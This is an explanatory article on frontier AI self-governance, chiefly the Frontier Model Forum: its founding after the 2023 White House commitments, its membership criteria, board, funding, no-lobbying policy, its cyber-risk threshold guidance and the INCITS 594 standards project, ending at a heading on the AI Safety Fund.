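# Industry self-governance of frontier AI and the Frontier Model Forum

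## Washington in mid-2023 and the meaning of industry self-governance

Industry self-governance of frontier AI, also called self-regulation, means that the companies building the most capable AI models set their own safety rules, individually or through a shared body, without being legally required to. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The main shared body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. Some people expected the Forum to work out safety standards before legislators could, and perhaps to make some legislation unnecessary. Others expected the companies to use it to keep legislators from regulating them. Both expectations came from a period of a few months in Washington when almost everyone involved agreed that AI needed rules but nobody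 had yet passed any.

### A public-safety problem without a statute

By the summer of 2023, chatbots and image generators had drawn a surge of investment and considerable alarm, much of it about deepfakes and disinformation. A smaller group of researchers worried about what the next models might be able to do. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that this was a matter for governments. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not commit their employers to its views. They feared that a future model could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or evade human control, but they did not claim that any model then on the market could do so.

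Their case for regulation rested on three features of the technology. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, and developers may miss them even after release. Developers also struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used. Finally, abilities spread from one group to another. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run the model) only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

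Washington had begun to respond before that paper came out. The White House called in the chief executives of AI companies on 4 May 2023, and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI on 16 May. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, called for a licensing regime for large models. Anderljung and colleagues cite two polls on whether a regulator should approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Support was 52 percent in January 2022 and 70 percent in a survey the following year. In June, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer presented a legislative framework. He then planned a series of closed-door forums to educate senators, starting in September.

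None of this was law, and although general statutes on matters such as privacy still applied to AI companies, no federal statute governed how a company developed or released a frontier model. The nearest thing to a federal rulebook was the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which companies were free to ignore. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, dates that framework to six months before the July commitments. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, said that binding requirements would take time and that voluntary promises gave "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

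### The commitments of 21 July 2023

Those promises came from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden White House published them on 21 July 2023 as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short preface followed by eight numbered commitments.

Two of the eight commitments concern safety. The companies promised to red-team major new models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and to use independent experts for part of that work. The risks to test for include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments. Two more commitments concern security. The companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models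 against theft, including by insiders, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four concern public trust: marking AI-generated audio and images, publishing a report on each significant new model, researching societal risks, and building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can check only some of these promises. They can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but almost none of them can see how well it guards its weights. The promise to support research on society's greatest challenges is so vague that it is hard to imagine a company breaking it.

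The commitments name no auditor and set no penalty for breaking them. The day they were announced, the Associated Press reported, in a story Fortune carried as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), that some of them called for third-party oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told reporters that history suggested many tech companies fail to honour voluntary pledges.

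The July commitments were narrower in scope than the headlines implied. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so they covered no product on the market when they were signed. A company that later released a model weaker than GPT-4 could argue that these commitments did not cover that release. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies signed on 12 September. In their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the comparison is with each company's own most advanced model. This was presumably a practical change, since a company well behind the leaders might never have had a model in scope under the July wording. The September text also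 made information sharing subject to privacy law and contractual obligations.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, identified other gaps. The companies had not said how they would decide whether to release a model's weights to the public, a question on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. They also had not said how a bad red-teaming result would affect a launch. A company could find something alarming in testing, publish the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

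Two clauses matter most for the history of the Forum. In the second commitment, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. In the opening paragraph, they said they intended the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." The September signatories also accepted both clauses.

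Five days after the July announcement, four of the seven companies launched the Forum. Five days is too short to design an industry body, so the founders had probably been preparing it while they negotiated with the White House. The launch partly fulfilled one of the companies' commitments, and the list of commitments included an expiry condition that anticipated law. The administration went further in its preface, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also announced that the administration was drafting an executive order and pursuing bipartisan legislation.

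The expiry condition is weaker than it looks, however. The word "intend" describes a plan and creates no duty. The drafters did not specify whose regulations would count, which mattered because the European Union was negotiating its own AI law, or who would judge whether a new law covered substantially the same issues. Most importantly, a company can accept that its promises will lapse when a law arrives and still lobby against every proposed law. Ee and O'Brien noted the ambiguity within weeks, writing that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be a building block for regulation or a blocker to it.

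### From company policy to statute

"Self-governance" covers arrangements that constrain companies to very different degrees. In *Self-Regulation*, a legal encyclopedia entry, Ogus (1997) applies the term to arrangements ranging from private ones that make no use of legal rules to systems of delegated rules that the state enforces. The simplest way to place an arrangement within that range is to ask who writes the rules, who checks whether companies follow them, and who can punish a company that does not.

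| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company's policy | The company | The company, or an auditor it chooses | Nobody with formal power; customers, staff and investors may object |
| Trade association or similar industry body | The member companies together | Usually each member for itself | The association, at most by expelling a member |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry-run body | That body's own inspectors | That body, by fines, suspension or expulsion, often under a government supervisor |
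| Co-regulation | Industry, with the state's approval, or the state in outline and industry in detail | Industry, the state or both | Usually the state |
| Statute | The legislature, with an agency filling in detail | A public agency | The agency and the courts |

The typical company policy in this field is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which model capabilities will trigger which tests and safeguards. The developer can rewrite it at any time. A trade association adds some pressure from other companies, but it usually also represents its members to government. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft, responded to the July commitments by saying that it looked forward to working with Congress on legislation.

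The big change is between the second and third rows of the table, where a company loses the power to judge its own conduct. American stockbrokers work under this kind of arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes rules for them and can fine them or bar them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In co-regulation, the state is a partner from the start. Anderljung and colleagues describe a European example from the 1980s, the New Approach to product safety, in which legislators set broad requirements and relied on technical standards to specify what a phrase such as "sufficiently robust" means for a given product.

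Statutes also vary in strictness. In the milder version that Anderljung and colleagues consider, a supervisory authority acts after a breach by naming the offender, imposing a fine or, in a serious case, barring the company from the market. In the stricter version, a company needs a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to train one, much as airlines, banks and drug makers need permission to operate. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and they thought that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The Associated Press reported that some experts and smaller competitors also worried that heavy compliance costs might protect OpenAI, Google and Microsoft from newcomers.

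The White House commitments fit none of the five rows neatly. Government officials brokered the rules, which is a feature of co-regulation. But each company checked its own compliance and no one could punish it for falling short, so in practice the commitments worked like seven company policies with the same wording.

### Substitute, precursor and complement

Self-governance can be a substitute for statute, a precursor to it, or a complement to it. Pre-release testing illustrates the difference. If self-governance is a substitute, companies test their models because they have promised to, and Congress never requires testing because the promise works well enough. If it is a precursor, companies test under their own rules for a few years and learn which tests are useful, and Congress then makes testing a legal duty. If it is a complement, a statute requires companies to test, and an industry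 body works out how.

On their face, the White House commitments describe self-governance as a precursor to regulation. Anderljung and colleagues saw it the same way. They called self-regulation "an important first step" because it builds expertise and organisations that a regulator can later use, but they thought it unlikely to protect the public by itself. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons against using it as a substitute for regulation. First, competition will probably push developers to spend too little on safety. Second, an accident could do more damage to outsiders than the developer could pay for. Third, democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. Better industry practice might at least partly answer the first two objections, but the third would hold even if companies behaved perfectly.

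Self-governance looks the same at first whether it is a substitute for legislation or a precursor to it, because in both cases companies publish rules and no statute exists. The difference shows only when a legislator introduces a bill on the same subject. A company that regards its rules as a precursor has reason to support a sensible bill, while one that regards them as a substitute has reason to fight it. Opposition is still imperfect evidence, because a company may oppose a bill simply for being badly written.

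People in this debate use "preemption" for two different things, which causes confusion. Pre-emptive self-regulation is a political tactic in which an industry adopts its own rules so that legislators will feel less need to impose theirs. It has no legal force, so a legislature can still pass a law. Federal preemption is a legal doctrine under which federal law overrides state law. It limits what states such as California or New York may require of a company, and an industry cannot create it by adopting a code of conduct.

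A company might cite its voluntary rules when it asks Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress agreed but wrote no federal standard, the voluntary rules would be most of the rules that remained.

### The Partnership on AI

The Forum followed an earlier body of its kind, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that DeepMind formed with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft to discuss the ethics of AI and formulate best practices. DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) introduced it that September in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*. Its founders stated that it did not intend to lobby government (Fortune, 2016), and they gave board seats to academics and non-profit groups. The Partnership grew well beyond the industry, to 126 partner organisations in 16 countries by 2024, and added 13 more the following year according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

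In the table above, the Partnership belongs with the industry bodies that write guidance and let each member decide whether to follow it. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member, and wrote that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies." This is the view of one dissatisfied member, which also wanted outright bans on facial recognition that the Partnership was never likely to endorse. But Access Now had joined to change corporate behaviour, and the Partnership could not compel companies to change.

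Amazon and Meta (formerly Facebook), two of the three signatories of the July commitments that stayed out of the Forum at its launch, had been founding members of the Partnership. Since the commitment allowed a company to "establish or join" a forum "or mechanism", both could argue that they already belonged to one, although the Partnership worked on labour, media and fairness as well as safety. The Forum's four founders chose a narrower body. In the launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they acknowledged the work that governments had already done and tasked the Forum with advancing safety standards and evaluations for frontier models.

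## How the Forum was founded, who may join and who controls it

The four companies launched the Forum with a joint statement listing four objectives (Anthropic, 2023): to advance safety research, to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

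The last of these has little to do with making models safe. It closely resembles one of the White House commitments and probably came from it. By September 2024 the Forum listed only the other three as its aims.

The founders chose three areas of work for the first year. They would promote best practices, with an emphasis on safety standards. They would coordinate research on questions such as adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands attempts to trick it), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people struggle to check). This research would start with a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. They would also set up secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. They planned to draw on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw usually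 reports it privately so the owner can fix it before attackers learn of it.

When they founded the Forum, the companies did not bind themselves to do anything in particular with their own models. They did not promise to follow the best practices it would identify, and they named no auditor and set no penalty for a member that ignored its work. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the announcement that achieving AI's potential "requires oversight and governance", but the founders gave the Forum no power to oversee anyone.

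The omission of penalties is understandable, because four competitors trying to recruit other members were unlikely to start with fines, and the founders left the Forum's constitution for later. They promised a charter, funding arrangements, a working group and an executive board, plus an Advisory Board to guide strategy. They also planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design within weeks. That process could have produced stronger obligations but did not, and the Forum remains an industry body whose members each check their own conduct.

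### What counts as a frontier model

Read literally, the Forum's membership criterion excluded everyone, including the four founders. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, which the founders defined as large, versatile machine-learning systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". But a deployed model already exists, so it cannot be more capable than the most advanced existing models.

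They clearly did not mean this, and probably had the next generation of models in mind. The July 2023 commitments likewise covered only models more powerful than any already released. That makes sense for a promise about future launches but works badly as an entry test, because an applicant has to point to something it has already built.

By September 2024 the Forum had a better definition, which it was still using two years later. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged by either a range of conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

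The test's threshold on any given date is the best score among the models that were in wide use 12 months earlier. Any general-purpose model that scores above it counts as frontier, however far it trails the current leader. The best of those earlier models also counts, because the test compares it only with *other* models.

Figures from the Forum's executive director allow a rough test of this. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, stood at roughly 60 percent at the beginning of 2025. A year later the leading models, which he listed as Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, all scored around 80 percent. The bar in early 2026 was therefore about 60 percent, or perhaps a little lower, because the system with the top score at the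 start of 2025 was not necessarily in wide use by then. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all exceeded it by about 20 points.

These figures do not show whether the other three members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, qualified. None had a model among the leaders that Meserole named, so each would have needed its own model above 60 percent or a good result on another benchmark.

The same goes for companies outside the Forum, and the most likely candidate is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Musk signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that sets out controls for companies training and deploying frontier models. Executives of four Forum members also signed, as did the head of the chip maker Nvidia, which is not a member either. Signing the accord doesn't show how well xAI's models score on benchmarks,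 but xAI would have to be more than a year behind the leaders to fail the Forum's test, which seems unlikely for a company that the White House treats as one of them. The definition has no nationality condition, so a Chinese or French developer less than a year behind would pass too.

The threshold also rises every year. A newcomer that scored 75 percent in early 2026 would have passed comfortably. By early 2027, the three models at 80 percent will have been in wide use for a year, and the same newcomer would fail unless it had improved.

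The Forum's definition does not specify which benchmarks count or how many a model must lead on. A model could trail on software engineering and still qualify through an assessment of its biological capabilities. The Forum also does not define "widely deployed". If a company offers its strongest model only to selected customers, that model may never raise the standard that other companies' models must meet. The definition is good enough for deciding whom to invite to a working group, but a regulator who wanted to attach legal duties to it would have to define nearly every term more precisely.

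### From four members to six

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates* page. In its announcement, the Forum said that all members had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. "Building toward" is a broad criterion, since a company can meet it without ever having had a frontier model.

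After these two joined, Inflection was the only one of the seven companies behind the July 2023 commitments that was not a member. Meta disagreed with most of the other members about publishing model weights. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed its membership as part of the company's support for a "safer and open AI ecosystem". The Forum has not grown since, and Meserole counted the same six members in June 2026.

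The Frontier Model Forum's criteria for joining have changed more than its membership. Its *Membership* page set out the criteria in detail in June 2025, under the same three headings the founders had used in their outline.

| Criterion | July 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develop and deploy frontier models | Show the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale |
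| Safety | Demonstrate strong commitment to safety through technical and institutional approaches | Publicly acknowledge the public-safety and societal risks; publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them; show that safety reviews run throughout a model's lifecycle and may delay or suspend deployment; support safety research, including third-party evaluations |
| Contribution | Be willing to join and support the Forum's initiatives | Commit to taking part in workshops and other activities, and to funding the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years |

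In the first row, "and" has become "or", so under the 2025 wording a cloud company that runs other developers' models for its customers could qualify without a leading model of its own. The Forum also now asks for evidence of ability instead of an actual model, which makes the 12-month test less decisive than it looks.

The safety criteria, by contrast, became more demanding. A company cannot join if it denies that frontier models pose a risk to public safety, and outsiders can check whether an applicant has acknowledged the risks and published its guidelines. These conditions are modest for a developer that already has a safety framework.

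An applicant must show that its safety reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a model, but it need not have delayed or suspended one. The company runs these reviews itself, and its staff can decide what result is bad enough to stop a launch. The Forum has no say in that decision. If a member's reviewers recommended a delay and its chief executive overruled them, the member would not have broken any of the Forum's published rules.

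Applicants must also show that they support third-party evaluations, but this condition concerns support for research and does not require them to let an outside auditor examine their own safety practices. The published criteria include no schedule for re-examining members and no procedure for expelling them. If a company met the criteria in 2024 and later weakened its guidelines, the other five members might question it, but the criteria would not oblige the Forum to act.

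### Board, staff and money

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, the category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. Unlike a charity, which falls under 501(c)(3) and is supposed to serve the public, a business league may exist to serve the common interests of an industry. The Forum says it provides public benefits, and it may well do so, but its legal form does not require it to put the public ahead of its members.

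The Forum's voting members control it through the board. In its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, the Forum reported a single class of voting members. Each voting member appoints one director, and nobody else may appoint any. The directors that year included Makanju of OpenAI, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Nicklas Lundblad, who by elimination must have been Google's choice. The return also lists Meserole as executive director and secretary.

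The Forum also reported on that return that four of its five voting directors were independent. This is weak evidence of independence from the companies, because the tax definition depends mainly on whether a director takes pay from the non-profit or does substantial business with it. The four independent directors were therefore presumably the company appointees, and the fifth was Meserole, the only board member whose main job was the Forum.

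By the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the board had six company representatives:

- Nicole Foster, a director at Amazon Web Services
- Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic
- Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind
- Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance at Meta
- Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft
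- Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI

Four of the six people with authority over the Forum's budget and direction hold jobs in policy or external affairs, and none has a title that suggests running a safety research team. Engineers and researchers from the companies may still do much of the Forum's technical work.

Meserole came from outside the industry. Reuters (2023) reported his appointment on 25 October 2023 and noted that he had run the AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum had no employees for about three months after its launch, and Meserole was its only employee for roughly the next five, until March 2024. According to the Forum's tax return, the company directors each gave it about an hour a week.

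Members fund the Forum through dues. In its first year it took in $2 million in dues and spent just over $1 million. About a fifth of the spending went on legal fees, which is unsurprising for a new organisation of competitors, and another 16 percent went on advertising. The Forum had no independent audit of its accounts that year and no whistleblower policy. Neither gap is unusual for a start-up non-profit, although a safety body would ideally adopt a whistleblower policy quickly.

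The Forum's revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the annual report. Programmes took 61 percent of spending and administration took 35 percent. If the four founders split the first year's dues equally, each paid $500,000, and six members paying that amount would produce exactly $3 million. Neither document gives the fee, so this is a guess from round numbers. The budget is enough for a small expert office but far too small for an inspectorate able to examine six highly complex engineering operations.

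The Forum's research fund is separate. Reuters reported that the companies and outside partners initially committed more than $10 million to it. The Forum paid no grants from its own accounts in the first year.

Company control has some advantages. Developers are more likely to discuss their weaknesses in a body they trust, and their staff know things about frontier models that few outsiders do. But Meserole answers to representatives of the companies whose practices he is trying to improve. A member that found his proposed guidance expensive would have a vote on the board and provide part of the funding, while nobody on the board would represent the people the guidance was meant to protect.

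### The advisory board that did not appear

The founders had proposed an Advisory Board as a partial remedy for this. It would only have advised, but it would have given outsiders a recognised place in the organisation from which to object. The Partnership on AI had gone further by putting academics and non-profit groups on its governing board.

The Forum repeated its promise of an advisory board for over a year. When it appointed Meserole in October 2023, it said it would create the board in the coming months. In May 2024 its site still had the founding text, with the board due "over the coming months". By September 2024 it had rewritten the page to say that a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society, would inform its work.

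In its annual report of December 2025, the Forum named all six members of its operating board but no advisers. Its September 2026 description of its governance covers the executive director and the operating board but no longer mentions a global advisory board. None of these documents names an adviser or mentions a meeting of the advisory board. Most likely, the Forum never formed the advisory board and quietly dropped the plan after September 2024. The board may have met in private and left no public record, but that would have defeated much of its purpose.

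Outsiders take part in other ways. For instance, the Forum holds working groups on biological risk every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. The outside experts can influence a document but have no say in how the Forum sets its priorities.

### What the policy against lobbying leaves open

The Forum says that it does not lobby. This is its own choice, since American law allows a 501(c)(6) organisation to lobby, and the board could presumably reverse the policy. The available evidence suggests that the Forum has kept to it. On its first tax return, the Forum reported that any lobbying spending was in-house and came to $2,000 or less, which is consistent with spending nothing.

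Lobbying usually means pressing officials to pass, change or reject particular measures, and much contact with government falls outside that definition. The Forum was a founding member of the consortium that NIST set up around the US AI Safety Institute to develop ways of measuring AI safety (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*). By March 2026 the Forum's website had a section for public comments alongside its technical reports.

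Meserole's testimony shows how hard it can be to separate policy advice from lobbying. He told the subcommittee that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", and he endorsed no bill. But he advised policymakers to strengthen the voluntary channels companies already use to share information, rather than create entirely new ones. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share. He argued that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms of service.

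He argued, reasonably, that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. But a preference for voluntary channels over new institutions is a view about how the state should treat the industry, and it suits the six companies that fund the Forum. Legislators may give that view more weight when they hear it from a safety organisation with a no-lobbying policy than from a company lobbyist.

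The larger gap in the policy is that it binds only the Forum. Each member may still lobby for itself, and nothing in the published policy prevents a director from sitting on the Forum's board while arguing against a bill for their employer. Members do approach government separately. For example, Meserole's footnotes cite a letter on distillation that OpenAI sent to a House committee in February 2026.

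In another case, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed the September 2026 accord as individual companies. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Three of them had founded the Forum for the same purpose.

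## How the Forum writes safety practices and funds research

The Forum mostly produces written guidance. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. An issue brief usually covers a single question, such as what red teaming means or how to measure the computing power used to train a model. The technical reports cover how companies should put their existing safety frameworks into practice.

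A safety framework depends on its thresholds, the levels of capability that trigger tests or safeguards. Companies wrote their own frameworks before the Forum issued guidance on them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish how they would identify and manage intolerable risks, and every Forum member has since published a framework. The Forum issued a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and another on thresholds in February 2025. Four technical reports followed between April and August 2025, covering capability assessments (the tests and expert analysis by which a developer judges whether a model has reached a threshold), thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. A fifth report, in February 2026, applied these practices to cyberattacks.

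Specialists from the member companies work on this material in workshops and standing working groups. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the cyber risk group also draws on academia and government, and experts review its publications before release because details about attacks could help attackers.

Much of the detail in companies' experience is lost before publication. For example, engineers at one company might find that their model solved a hacking exercise only because the solution was in its training data. In the February report, that sort of experience appears as a general warning that success on some exercises may come from exposure to published solutions. Readers learn what to watch for, but not which company had the problem or how large it was.

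### The February 2026 report on cyber risks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) came out of discussions among experts at the member companies. It compares four kinds of threshold. The first is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The second is based on the likelihood or severity of harm, which nobody yet knows how to estimate reliably. The third is based on a specific capability, and the fourth on how much the model helps bring about a specific outcome, such as the takeover of a company's network.

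For cyber risk, five of the six members use thresholds based on capabilities, and Meta uses ones based on outcomes. The table paraphrases the main thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI each have several levels, and the table shows the one they call "High".

| Member | Whose attack the model helps | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Give material help in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
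| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Nobody's in particular; the threshold concerns results | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, find and exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |
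| Microsoft | A person of low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two warning signs: a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it can run an attack from start to finish by itself. The companies broadly agree on these signs, but their thresholds could classify the same model differently. A model that helped a beginner shut down a hospital using known flaws might cross Microsoft's threshold but not Amazon's, which requires new flaws.

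A developer following the report would begin with a threat model, an account of who might attack what and how. The Forum advises it to write out the steps an attacker must complete and find the bottlenecks where a model's help would matter most. The developer would then test whether the model is significantly better than existing resources at five tasks:

- planning an attack
- discovering a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about
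- developing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a system
- attacking a hardened target without human help

The Forum warns against basing a decision on a single test. Developers often test a model before they add safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. Red-teamers should attack the system as customers will use it. After release, the developer should keep checking its safeguards, since attackers will look for ways around them.

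The Forum leaves the hardest decisions to developers. Several thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledges that each company must judge for itself how much help that is. If a model cut the time a novice needs for an attack from ten weeks to five, one developer could call this significant and add safeguards, while another could call it tolerable and release the model. Both would be acting consistently with the report. The Forum also doesn't specify how much evidence a developer needs before concluding that a model has crossed a threshold, or which combination of safeguards to use. After two and a half years of joint work, its members had not agreed on what "significant" means, although many of these decisions depend on it. The Forum suggests that it might be useful for the industry to agree on a meaning.

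Members don't have to follow any of this. The Forum calls its list of safeguards "not prescriptive" and ends the report with a request for comments. Each member must publish guidelines, but these need not match the Forum's, so a member could change nothing in response to the report and remain in good standing.

### The standards route and INCITS 594

A formal standard would give the same material more weight. The private sector leads standard-setting in the United States. In a 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST described the federal government as just one of many participants. NIST also noted that technical groundwork usually has to come before a formal standard.

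In 2025 NIST was preparing a "zero draft" on testing AI systems, which it planned to submit to a private standards body as a starting point for a voluntary standard. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum drew on the consensus from its technical reports to suggest what the draft should contain.

A more direct route is through INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits INCITS to develop national standards. Project INCITS 594 is called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". In his testimony to Congress, Meserole cited a project record dated 14 May 2026. The following month, ANSI's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part.

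INCITS's committee on artificial intelligence will presumably do the drafting, together with whoever joins for this project. Its chair, Rohit Israni of the firm CertientAI, promoted the project in ANSI's notice. INCITS's *AI* page lists a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft in 2024. But its *Artificial Intelligence* page also lists Kaiser Permanente, John Deere and Lockheed Martin among that year's participants. A hospital group or a tractor maker is more likely to buy a frontier model than to build one, and buyers may want stricter terms than sellers do.

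Participating organisations vote on the text. ANSI's general rules call for a balance of interests among the voters, a period of public comment, and the agreement of more than a simple majority, though not unanimity. Unlike an issue brief, a standard is a text the Forum can propose but can't adopt alone. Its members still have an advantage in practice, because drafting a standard can take months of expert time, which Microsoft can spare more easily than a small charity can.

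At the end of July 2026 there was probably no standard yet, only an approved project to write one. *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), ANSI's programme for a conference on 29 July, called the framework "newly approved", which sounds like a finished text. However, ANSI had been inviting people to help develop it only six weeks earlier, and consensus standards take longer than that to develop. ANSI's account of the event, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), mentioned neither a draft nor a vote. It reported that speakers had discussed how thresholds and threat models can be used in place of evidence that nobody has yet collected.

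INCITS 594 would be voluntary, but a voluntary standard can gain force when contracts or courts refer to it. A bank could make conformity a term of its contract with a model developer, and a developer that fell short would be in breach. In a negligence case, a court could treat the standard as evidence of what a careful developer does. Compliance would not necessarily be a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a similar argument about the controls that AI companies agreed with the White House in 2026. It says that once companies have made public commitments, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish those that break them, and courts can better distinguish negligence from a gap in existing best practice.

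A legislature can go further and require developers to follow a standard or explain how they use it. By August 2026, three states had passed statutes on frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The trade site CIO Dive reported that OpenAI had written a framework in response to California's statute and expected to revise it in light of national and international risk management standards.

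### Writing down existing practice

The evidence largely supports the common objection that the Forum's members only write down what they already do. The Forum describes its cyber report as an outline of current developer approaches, and it compared only thresholds on which it saw consensus. The conference programme for INCITS 594 likewise describes a framework that draws on processes leading developers have published. A safeguard that one company uses and the other five find too expensive is unlikely to become a "best practice" this way.

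Compiling public policies doesn't require an industry body either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made its own catalogue of company frameworks, including those of firms outside the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also records substantial differences between frameworks that share the same headings. For example, xAI and the AI company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. The Forum can add inside knowledge, but much of its comparison of cyber thresholds comes from public documents.

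The argument for writing down common safety practices is that later rules will depend on them. A legislator can't sensibly require a "capability assessment" until someone has said what one consists of. In October 2023, within months of the Forum's launch, an outside paper, IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommended that either NIST or the Forum establish a consensus on the safety activities developers should perform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly incorporates company frameworks into reporting requirements.

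That last study assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This approach judges frameworks by what a dangerous industry ought to do, which a survey of AI companies can't determine.

The reply seems right about vocabulary and method. If six competitors use the same terms and describe their tests in the same way, a regulator can build on that work instead of spending its first year on definitions. The reply is much less convincing about how strict the rules should be, because a lower threshold means more delay and expense for the companies that set it. The Forum's documents are least specific about how strict thresholds should be.

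### The AI Safety Fund

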